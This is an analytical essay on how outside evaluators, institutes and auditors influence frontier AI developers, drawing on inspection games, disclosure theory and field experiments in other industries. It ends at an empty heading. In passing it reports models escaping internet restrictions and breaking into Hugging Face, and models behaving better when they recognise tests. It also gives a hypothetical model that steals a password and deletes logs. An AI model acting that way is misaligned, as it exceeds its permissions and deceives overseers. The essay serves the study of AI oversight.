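# How outside expert bodies can influence developers of advanced AI systems

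## Who the outside bodies are and what they can press on

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Policy researchers call these companies frontier developers. Outside expert bodies are groups with technical expertise that examine a developer's models and practices, or advise the developer on them, without being under its management. Most of these bodies cannot order a developer to do anything. They affect public safety only when they change what a developer does, and their work often concerns a powerful system that the developer has already built.

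### The bodies

Commissioned evaluators test models by agreement with the developer. METR, a non-profit, measures how much models can do on their own and reviews developers' written arguments that the risks are acceptable. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. It became a public benefit corporation in 2026 and announced a pilot that puts six of its staff inside OpenAI for four months.

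Government institutes do similar work with public money. The UK AI Security Institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Developers also create bodies of their own, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors. Statutory panels get their role from a law, such as the EU's AI Act, which provides for a scientific panel of independent experts that can formally warn European regulators about a model.

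The last group is uninvited critics, who rate or audit companies from public information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, the published rules on which risks a developer tests for and how it will respond if they appear. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and Anthropic's was the highest.

One organisation can be more than one kind of outside body. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks most of METR's recent model evaluations as partnerships with a developer, but marks its 2025 report on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement". Evaluators also do not always want to be called overseers. In an early notice, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it did not intend to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

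Outside evaluation of advanced AI systems is limited. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's behaviour and risks. Developers had run 68% of these evaluations internally, and some of the outside evaluators took money from the developers they were helping to evaluate. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that the evaluators share funders, board members and former employers with one another and with the industry. Such ties could start capture, the drift of an overseer towards the interests of the organisation it oversees, but they do not by themselves show that anyone has softened a finding.

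Government bodies are exposed to a different kind of influence, from elsewhere in government. PBS News, in *AP sources* (2026), reported that the White House had asked staff at the US testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office.

### Five levers

A lever is a way for an outside body to make one decision more or less attractive to a developer than another. Wehner compiled the list in *15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies* (2025) after a day's thought, and did not test how well any of the levers work. An outside expert body can use five of the fifteen. Many of the others belong to groups such as chip suppliers and job applicants.

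An outside body can influence a developer through information when it tells decision-makers something they did not know or could not credibly deny. Developers mostly describe outside testing this way. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI calls it additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safety measures. This kind of influence requires no threat, but it does require someone inside the developer who would act differently with better information.

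Outside bodies can influence a developer through its reputation with customers, staff, investors or officials. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, expected reliable information to help users choose between systems and push developers to behave more responsibly. Employees may matter as much as users, because the companies compete hard for a small pool of researchers, who care what their friends think of their work.

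A finding has legal force when it can trigger a duty, an investigation, a penalty or a lawsuit. Outside bodies can also apply commercial pressure through customers, investors and insurers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a credible audit could help a developer win government contracts and give insurers the data to price a policy. Some insurers now exclude AI harms altogether. Wehner notes that insurance is limited because nobody would be left to claim a payout after an existential catastrophe.

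The fifth lever is a formal position in the company's decision-making, such as a right to be consulted, a power to appoint directors, or a veto. Working inside the company does not by itself count as one. An embedded evaluator, who works there with nearly the same access as its staff, may see almost everything and still have no say in what the company decides.

Most outside bodies directly control only the informational lever. Journalists, regulators, courts and buyers control the reputational, legal and commercial levers, and outside bodies supply them with evidence they can use. Much of an outside body's influence therefore depends on whether these groups get the evidence and care about it.

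### What changes once the system exists

A developer that decides against a model before training it saves the cost of training. Once the model is trained, that money is spent, and holding the model back also means giving up revenue. Rivals are close behind, so a developer that delays release by a month may permanently lose customers. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest, in which a company pursuing speed and market position also judges whether its own product is too risky to sell. They mention pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early, and add that if only some developers accept scrutiny, those developers bear costs that the others avoid.

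Developers also use their strongest models for their own research and engineering, often long before releasing them to customers. In 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing got round restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

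Outsiders also know less than the developer, which has the training records, the internal logs and the staff who built the model, while they see only what it hands over. Anderljung and colleagues note that tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years, though they also allow for a more innocent failure, in which a developer has not looked for such evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company is letting evaluators in to close this gap in knowledge, and that it cannot publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors.

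Although a finished system weakens outside bodies' influence in some ways, it can also strengthen their case. A recording of an existing model doing something dangerous is much harder for executives to dismiss than a warning about a model nobody has trained, which is a forecast they can dispute indefinitely.

Six decisions remain open after the developer has built the system.

| Decision | What the developer still has to settle |
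|---|---|
| Release | Whether to offer the model, when, and to which customers |
| Safeguards | Which requests to block, what to monitor, how well to guard the model against theft |
| Internal use | Which tasks and permissions to give the model inside the company |
| Further training | Whether to go on making the model stronger, and how fast |
| Disclosure | What to tell users, officials and the public about capabilities, risks and incidents |
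| Withdrawal | Whether to restrict or recall a model already on offer |

Outside bodies may be able to press developers on further training, since developers have slowed it before. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a run of incidents. Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on how it released the model. A company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download and copy.

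### From a finding to a changed decision

To change a decision, an outside body must get access, make a finding, and communicate it to people with the power to act on it. Those people must then decide what the developer should do, and someone must check that the developer did it.

Suppose a developer's engineers have handed most of their routine programming to a new model. In 6 of 400 trial tasks, the model lacks permission to open a file, so it copies an employee's password from a shared folder, uses it to open the file, and deletes the record of having done so.

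Outside testers first need the right access. The behaviour appears only when the model has the company's internal tools, so a tester using the public interface will never see it. Brundage and colleagues found that at the start of 2026 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and that early access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch. Anderljung and colleagues observe that whoever controls access has a de facto veto over outside scrutiny.

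Even an evaluator who gets access may miss the behaviour. It occurs in 1.5% of tasks, so a team with time for only 50 tasks would have about a 47% chance of never seeing it (0.985 to the power of 50). The model may also behave better when it recognises a test. If the result is clear, the company's engineers may still blame the deleted records on a fault in the test. Evaluators and companies have disagreed before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks the more basic problem is that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute.

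The evaluator then has to report its findings publicly. If the developer has a redaction right, meaning a contractual right to remove information from the public report, it might leave only a sentence about "concerns over permissions", with no password and no rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers could not check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

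One proposed remedy is to give different readers different versions of the report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concerns private bodies, licensed by government, that would check whether developers keep risks within set bounds. The developer and the body's official overseer would receive the full report, and the public would get a formal statement of the evaluation's result, scope and limitations.

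Even a full report can go to the wrong person. If the password finding goes to the engineer who runs the monitoring software, that engineer can improve the monitoring but cannot delay a launch. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends making a named senior employee accountable for the response, and taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board and, if that fails, to government. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than a hundred signatories, asks that evaluators be free to speak to boards promptly and without a filter.

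The executives may accept the finding in full and still go ahead. Cutting the model off from shared folders would slow all their engineers for weeks, so they choose a less disruptive fix, an automatic warning when the model accesses a password. In that case the finding has reached the people who make the decision but changed little.

Someone then has to check whether the warning works and whether it carries over to the next version of the model. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer publish which recommendations it accepts and report on its progress. There is some precedent for this. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, along with OpenAI's follow-up.

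The chance that a real problem leads to a verified change is the product of the chances of success at the six steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded. If every step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole path succeeds 53% of the time. At 80% a step, the figure is 26%. If five steps succeed 90% of the time but one, such as reaching an audience with power, succeeds only 20% of the time, the total is about 12%. Perfect access would raise it to 13%, while improving the weak step to 50% would raise it to 30%. Better access, which evaluators have spent much of 2026 asking for, therefore helps little if the main weakness is at a later step. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the chances for any real developer.

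### What counts as influence

An outside body influences a decision when the developer would have decided differently without it. A two-week delay counts if the company would otherwise have launched on time. Keeping a safeguard counts if executives meant to drop it and changed their minds because a review was coming, even though outsiders would see no change. A fix that engineers had already scheduled does not count, even if the evaluator recommended it and the company publicly thanked the evaluator.

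Influence in that last case is hard to measure. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers may invest in stronger protections earlier because they expect independent review, and this effect leaves no finding or response to record. Confidentiality hides other cases. After an incident, evaluators, journalists, customers and the company's own staff may all press for the same change at once. It is then hard to tell who persuaded the developer, whose own account may be self-interested.

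Stephen Casper and colleagues, in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

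The 86% figure measures public credit, so it can understate or overstate outsiders' influence. A company that quietly repairs a fault adds to the 86%, while one that credits an evaluator for a change it had already planned adds to the other 14%. The figure is still bad news for accountability, because outsiders cannot check a response they cannot see, but it does not show that developers ignored 86% of the warnings.

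Researchers cannot observe what a developer would have decided without the outside body, so they have to estimate it indirectly. They use formal models to work out how a developer with given incentives would act with and without an inspector. Experiments in other industries come closest to observing both cases, because researchers can assign audits or publicity to some firms and not to others, though factories and AI companies differ in ways that matter. Histories of bank supervision or reactor inspection cover longer periods and higher stakes, but they involve many causes at once. For AI developers, the evidence consists mostly of counts of public responses, evaluators' reports, company board records, and legal documents. The most useful of these are dated, because a fix made before a finding cannot have resulted from it.

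## What models of inspection and disclosure predict

*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the game theory of inspection to arms control and disarmament problems in the 1960s. Formal models of this kind can show how a few quantities combine, and where an outside expert body has most to gain or lose, but they cannot forecast what a particular AI company will do. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrations, not estimates for any real company.

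### When fixing a problem pays

Suppose a developer knows about a problem in a finished AI model, and fixing it would cost c, counting both engineering time and lost sales. If the developer leaves the problem alone, outsiders find it with probability p. The finding then has a probability q of reaching someone who can impose a cost on the developer, such as a regulator or a large customer. Call that cost L. A developer that cares only about money will fix the problem if

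p × q × L ≥ c

The reasoning follows Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), which treated offenders as people who weigh their gains against the chance and size of a punishment.

Suppose the fix costs $40 million, p is 0.6 and q is 0.5. A developer that leaves the problem alone then has a 30% chance of losing L, so the fix saves it money on average only if L is more than about $133 million.

Redaction, which Anthropic has already used on a METR report, lowers q, because officials and customers who cannot see the evidence may not realise how serious the problem is. Weak access lowers p. A close rival raises c, because the developer loses more by delaying.

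| Case | p | q | c ($ million) | L needed ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.5 | 40 | 133 |
| Redaction | 0.6 | 0.2 | 40 | 333 |
| Weak access | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40 | 400 |
| Close rival | 0.6 | 0.5 | 120 | 400 |
| All three | 0.2 | 0.2 | 120 | 3,000 |

Each change alone makes the required cost two and a half to three times as large. Together they multiply it by more than twenty, even though the evaluator still has some access and publishes a report.

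*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar condition for companies that handle personal data. A company complies only if compliance costs less than the probability of detection times the sum of the fine and its other losses. Better detection raises the expected value of both the fine and the other losses, while a bigger fine raises only the expected fine. In one of the work's examples, an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching a given fault in one audit and about a 69% chance over three annual audits. The second figure is less reassuring for AI, because a developer may have replaced the model before the third audit. More sensitive or better-targeted tests would raise the chance of catching the fault in the first audit.

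The inequality treats p as fixed, but p depends on how hard inspectors choose to look. If L doubles from $133 million to $267 million, the detection rate needed to make the fix pay halves to 0.3, so an inspector can look half as often. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector $1 million and catching a fault is worth $5 million to them. Inspecting is then worthwhile only while at least one in five developers has left a fault in place, so the violation rate settles at one in five whatever the size of L. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes this "paradox of penalties" and the laboratory experiments on it. Higher penalties reduced inspection in those experiments, but offenders responded to penalties more strongly than the theory predicts. The paradox is probably weaker for an evaluator with a fixed budget and a duty to examine every release, because that evaluator does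 not inspect less when violations become rare.

Rivals raise c, and they also make each company's best choice depend on what the other does. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models companies racing to be first with a new AI capability. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Suppose skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the prize is large, and nobody inspects. The model's payoffs then imply that two companies do better if both are careful than if both are reckless whenever the risk of disaster exceeds about 33%. But a company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or reckless will choose caution only if the risk exceeds about 78%. Between those figures, both companies may skip safety work even though both would do better if they were careful. Inspection can help because a company caught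 skipping safety work has to slow down, which removes some of the advantage of skipping it. The 33% threshold counts only the companies' payoffs, so if a disaster also harms the public, caution is worthwhile at much lower risks.

The inequality also assumes that the developer already knows about the problem and gains nothing from fixing it beyond avoiding L. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. Developers often do not know what their models will do, and a fault that worries outsiders may also be wasting the company's own engineers' time. If the fix is worth $15 million to the developer apart from avoiding L, the L required in the starting case falls from $133 million to about $83 million. An evaluator can therefore change the developer's decision just by pointing out the fault and the benefit of fixing it.

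### Silence as bad news

Outsiders may not need to find a problem themselves if they can make a developer's silence look suspicious. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sellers who can prove their product's quality will disclose it even when no law requires them to.

In a simple model of disclosure, quality runs evenly from 0 to 1, each seller knows its own quality, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If nobody discloses, buyers assume the average quality, 0.5, so every seller above 0.5 gains by proving its quality. Once those sellers disclose, the rest average only 0.25, so sellers above 0.25 disclose as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing.

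The process stops early if disclosure is costly. Let disclosure cost k, in the same units as quality, and let t be the quality of a seller who is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. This seller gets t − k by disclosing and t/2, the average quality of everyone below t, by staying silent. The two are equal when t = 2k, so only sellers above 2k disclose. If k is 0.2, then 40% of sellers stay silent, and buyers treat a seller at 0.38 the same as one at 0.02. If k is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses. Smith credits the model of costly disclosure to Robert Verrecchia's 1983 work in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

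For a frontier developer, k could be large. Evidence about safety may reveal training methods, and Charnock and colleagues note that a court may be able to demand board minutes and incident reports once the developer has shared them with an evaluator. Competitors who hear that a model has a dangerous skill also learn that the skill is within reach, the problem that *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) is named for. Some of these risks are greatest for developers with something alarming to report, so the companies that outsiders most want to hear from have more reason to stay silent.

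Unravelling also fails if the audience cannot tell whether the seller has any information. Smith traces this case to the accounting theorist Ronald Dye. Suppose half of all developers have never run a certain test, and the audience does not know which half. A silent developer might then be hiding a bad result or have no result. If quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosure is free, developers that ran the test will hide any result below about 0.41.

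An outside body can prevent a developer from hiding that it has a result by confirming that a test took place. Charnock and colleagues consider, among other options, a public statement that gives the developer's name and the purpose and dates of a review, but none of the findings. They regard this as weak transparency, which it is on its own, but readers would know that a result exists and could draw their own conclusions if the developer never released it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes making "insufficient evidence" a valid finding, so that a developer could not improve its result by withholding information.

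Such measures could backfire if the developer can decline a review. A developer that expects readers to punish silence about a completed review has more reason not to commission one. Charnock and colleagues warn of a related bias in one-off reviews, which developers may be more willing to arrange when they expect favourable findings. Reviews on a fixed schedule are less prone to this bias.

Unravelling requires an audience that notices what is missing, and this may be its least realistic assumption for AI. Safety has no single agreed scale. A developer can publish forty reassuring results and leave out one bad one, and a reader who does not know which tests were run will not notice the omission. Specialists might, but most customers probably would not.

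### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

A developer that must show some outside approval can look for an evaluator who will give it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of loans chose and paid the agencies that rated those bundles. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models an agency tempted to understate risk to win business, and a seller that buys only the most favourable rating. In the model, agencies inflate their ratings more when many investors take ratings at face value, and when getting caught would do little harm to their reputation. Bolton and his coauthors expect both conditions to be more common in booms.

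They also find that two competing agencies serve investors worse than a single monopoly agency does if agencies follow the same rating policy in both cases, because sellers can shop for ratings only when there is more than one agency.

Suppose an unsafe AI model has a 20% chance of passing each of four independent evaluations. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If the developer publishes only the pass, the public sees an approval from an evaluator with a respectable record.

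How much evaluator shopping misleads readers depends on whether they know about it. Suppose half of all models are unsafe and evaluators always pass the safe ones. If a model passes with one assigned evaluator, there is about a 17% chance that it is unsafe. If the developer could try all four evaluators and show only a pass, the chance is about 37%. Readers who know about the shopping can correct for it, but trusting readers will still use the 17% figure.

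Bolton and colleagues recommend that sellers pay for a rating before they learn what it is, and that every rating become public. In the example, publication would almost always expose an unsafe model's failing ratings, since all four evaluators would wrongly pass it only 0.16% of the time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* goes further and proposes that developers not choose their own evaluators. Developers would pay into a compulsory fund, and a separate administrator would assign the evaluator. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. The evaluator's pay would not depend on a favourable result or rise with the number of failures found.

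Other designs keep the competition and try to control it. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that private regulators compete to sell their services to AI companies while government checks that they achieve public goals. Bova and colleagues studied how government should pay such regulators and found that a bounty paid only for catching unsafe behaviour works badly, because a good regulator deters the behaviour and loses its income. Regulators then have little reason to invest in better tests, and companies learn that they can take risks again. Bova and colleagues prefer to pay regulators unless government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. Government would then need enough expertise to find what regulators missed. Field experiments with auditors in other industries can test payment rules like these more directly than a model can.

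The 59% figure holds only if evaluators make independent mistakes. Evaluators who share training, methods and funders will tend to miss the same things. If their mistakes are identical, four attempts are no better for the developer than one, and the extra opinions give the public no new information. Shopping among four evaluators may also be rare while so few organisations can do the work and developers allow only a few weeks for it. A developer can more easily shop over scope, by inviting an evaluator who specialises in something other than the suspected weakness. Most evaluators of frontier models also don't issue a single grade like AAA, though the parallel with credit ratings will become closer if laws or insurers begin to require a certificate.

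### Access that the developer can withdraw

An evaluator who takes no fee may still depend on the developer for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

Suppose an evaluator has found something serious. Publishing it brings a benefit b, which may include a warning to the public and a reputation for candour. The developer responds by ending the evaluator's access, which was worth v in each period. Let δ be the weight that the evaluator gives to the next period relative to the present one. The lost access is then worth

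δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

and the evaluator publishes only if b is larger. With δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9v, so the finding has to be worth more than nine periods of access. An evaluator who cares less about the future, with δ at 0.5, needs a benefit of only one period's access.

In this model, better access can reduce the outside pressure on a developer, because it raises v. Evaluators who move from a public interface to working inside the company will find more problems, but they also have more to lose by publishing them. Suppose the move raises p from 0.2 to 0.6, while caution about publishing lowers q from 0.5 to 0.15. The product p × q falls from 0.10 to 0.09. The evaluator finds three times as many problems, but the developer faces slightly less outside pressure to fix them.

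The threshold of 9v assumes that retaliation is certain and immediate. If the developer would cut off a critic only 20% of the time, the threshold falls to 1.8v. If a contract guarantees access for four more periods whatever the evaluator publishes, it falls to about 5.9v. Retaliation also carries a risk for the developer, since dropping a well-known evaluator just after a critical report could itself look like bad news. But if one developer's reaction makes others wary of the same evaluator, v is larger than the value of access to a single company.

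Rules on conflicts of interest deal with only part of this dependence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, and they point to an existing standard that requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job at a developer they have assessed. They also propose a contractual promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work. These measures reduce what evaluators stand to lose by being candid, but evaluators may still want the developer to invite them back.

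Treating the choice as one between publishing and silence is also too simple, because an evaluator can report privately, which may get the problem fixed, or publish a softer version. Charnock and colleagues take the risk of softening seriously. Outsiders would find it hard to detect, because a cautious report looks much the same whether the evidence was weak or the evaluator feared losing access.

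### Persuasion backed by sanctions

In the inspection inequality, a company is a single decision-maker that considers only money. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, reject that assumption, drawing on Braithwaite's interviews and observations in coal mining, drug manufacturing and nursing homes. Some managers exploited inspectors who relied on persuasion. Others made costly improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted, because they thought it was right or because it was the law. Treating these managers as cheats insulted them and could destroy their goodwill.

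Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want regulators to begin with persuasion, escalate when a company refuses to cooperate, and relent when it complies. They arrange the sanctions in a pyramid. Persuasion is the broad base, where most cases should end. The levels above it are, in ascending order, warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of a licence, and permanent loss of the licence.

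Intermediate penalties matter because a regulator whose only power is drastic can rarely use it. Suppose a regulator could close a developer's business, costing the developer $2 billion, but would do so after only 1% of findings. If the probability of a finding, p, is 0.6, the expected cost to the developer is $12 million, which is too low to justify a $40 million fix. A $200 million restriction that the regulator would impose after half of findings has an expected cost of $60 million, which is enough to justify the fix. Penalties that increase over time also discourage stalling. If the penalty stays the same however long negotiations last, the developer profits from delay, and a few months may cover much of an AI model's commercial life.

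In an earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found a group of "benign big guns". These agencies had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or keeping a new drug off the market, but hardly ever used them. The pattern fits the theory, but Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that they could not tell from the data whether such agencies achieved more than others.

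Inspectors can also help people inside the company who already want the change. Braithwaite watched coal mine safety directors take inspectors aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and ask them to insist on it. An AI company's safety staff could use an outside evaluator in the same way, provided someone at head office has reason to worry about the evaluator's report.

The Australian agencies were more cooperative when they regulated a few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back repeatedly, and recruited many inspectors from that industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the same conditions make regulatory capture more likely. Frontier AI meets most of these conditions, since it has only a handful of companies and a small pool of experts.

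They propose bringing in a third party, usually a public interest group such as a trade union or an environmental organisation. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. It could then challenge a regulator who had grown too friendly with the company, and rival groups could compete to replace it if it too grew friendly with the company. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite argues that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. The 1992 book calls its case for third parties purely theoretical, and concedes that the arrangement fails where the weaker party has neither power nor information.

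Information and independence are both scarce in AI. An evaluator has information about a model, but often on terms the developer sets, while a consumer group is independent but usually cannot examine a model. Giving a consumer group everything the regulator sees would also spread details that could help attackers. The third party, alongside the regulator and the developer, might therefore have to be a second technical body whose access the developer could not withdraw.

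Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, ask how much the pyramid helps regulators who struggle to detect violations and deploy their staff. The pyramid concerns what to do with a company that an inspector has already found at fault, so it does not increase p. *Responsive Regulation (5)* (2020), part of a blog series reviewing the theory, defends the theory as much more than a set of pyramids, which are only one way of applying its central idea.

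Two of the pyramid's requirements are especially doubtful for frontier AI. The first is that a government, a court or a major customer must supply the upper steps. The second is that early offences must be small enough to survive, so that the regulator can escalate gradually. A regulator can begin with a warning when a nursing home keeps poor records. But if the first serious lapse could release a dangerous model's weights or cause a catastrophe, the regulator would need powers to intervene before the lapse, and would have to be willing to start near the top of the pyramid.

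## Experiments on auditors, publicity and supervision in other industries

Economists have tested several of these predictions on real firms. Some randomly chose which firms got a new kind of audit. Others relied on circumstances that approximated random assignment, such as a secret cutoff for press releases or an office move that drove away a region's bank supervisors.

### Auditors whom the polluter does not choose

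Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the ordinary rules a factory hires and pays its own auditor, who measures air and water pollution on three visits a year and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) asked whether auditors would report more honestly if the factory neither chose nor paid them, and whether factories would then pollute less.

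Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an ordinary audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and put a random half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each one an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

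Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table gives the share of readings for soot and dust from boilers that fell just inside the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| System | Auditors' reports | Colleges' repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory hires the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central pay, repeat readings | 39% | 14% |

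Auditors hired by the factory reported only 7% of soot and dust readings above the legal limit, while the colleges reported 59%. The auditors' readings bunched just under the limit, which real pollution doesn't do. Auditors who invent readings might choose ones that narrowly pass because they attract less attention than very low ones.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old system were false passes. The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, where their pay and future work no longer depended on the factory. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore probably don't explain the result.

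About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that average pollution at the factories under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The average fell because the dirtiest factories polluted less. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

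The regulator's pattern of penalties probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants that were above the limit by less than one and a half times. In terms of the inspection inequality, honest audits raised the chance that a bad reading would reach the regulator, but only the worst polluters faced a loss large enough to justify the cost of cleaning up.

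The pollution result is less solid than the reporting result. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated fall in pollution to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because those factories already had bad records. They also tested the reforms as one package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for them at the same time. The two-year experiment may also have been too short to show whether auditors would eventually learn to bribe the people who checked them.

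Inspecting plants more often achieved much less. In a companion experiment, published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the same four economists doubled the inspection rate at some of Gujarat's plants and found only a slight improvement in compliance. The extra inspections went to randomly chosen plants and found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves.

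### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In May 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. Because OSHA did not announce the cutoff, a workplace fined $41,000 was much like one fined $39,000, except that the local newspaper was more likely to write about it. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this difference to test whether publicity about one workplace makes others safer.

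A working-paper version of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) compared the neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff with the neighbours of those just below it, counting as neighbours workplaces in the same sector and within five kilometres. Over the next three years, inspectors found an average of 2.36 violations at neighbours of workplaces below the cutoff and 0.45 fewer at neighbours of those above it. But the regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each press release issued, a 73% reduction from the average of 2.36.

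That step assumes that crossing the cutoff changed only the chance of publicity, and several checks support this. Johnson tried a series of made-up cutoffs and found no effect at any of them. Two regions had already used the $40,000 rule for years before 2009, and the effect appears in their earlier data but not in that of the other regions. Serious accidents fell too, with inspections prompted by a death or several hospitalisations about half as common among neighbours of workplaces above the cutoff as among neighbours of those below it.

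According to the published paper, one press release improves compliance as much as 210 inspections. The 2017 version put the figure at 40 and described it as conservative because it counted only neighbours within five kilometres. Much of the difference probably comes from counting workplaces over a wider area. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports that violations fell by about 36% within ten kilometres and by around 30% within fifty, an area that contains a great many workplaces. The estimated effect also changed between versions. Johnson (2014), an early draft, put the fall at 33% and found that it faded the longer the policy ran, whereas the 2017 version found that it lasted for the full three years. The direction of the effect is more reliable than any of these exact figures.

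After the press releases, neighbouring employers improved only where local unions were strong, but there they improved substantially, even if their own workers did not belong to a union. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) says the most likely explanation is leverage: bad publicity helps workers to make demands, and unions help them to press those demands. Johnson (2022), in slides on *Regulation by Shaming*, adds that the effect was larger in places with robust local newspapers. Being reminded that OSHA existed, or learning what its inspectors were looking for, seem not to explain the improvement, because employers would then have fixed the kinds of violation that the press releases described, and other kinds fell by at least as much.

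The press releases also depended on who ran the government. The trade magazine ENR reported that OSHA stopped issuing enforcement releases for a time under the first Trump administration. In February 2025, *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* (Humber, 2025) noted that none had appeared since 16 January. They had resumed by early 2026, according to OSHA's *News Releases* page. Inspections fell as well, from 29,229 between April and September 2024 to 23,531 in the same months of 2025, according to the safety magazine ISHN, and inspectors recorded 42% fewer wilful violations. The drop in violations could reflect safer workplaces or less searching by inspectors.

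### Which companies respond to a bad rating

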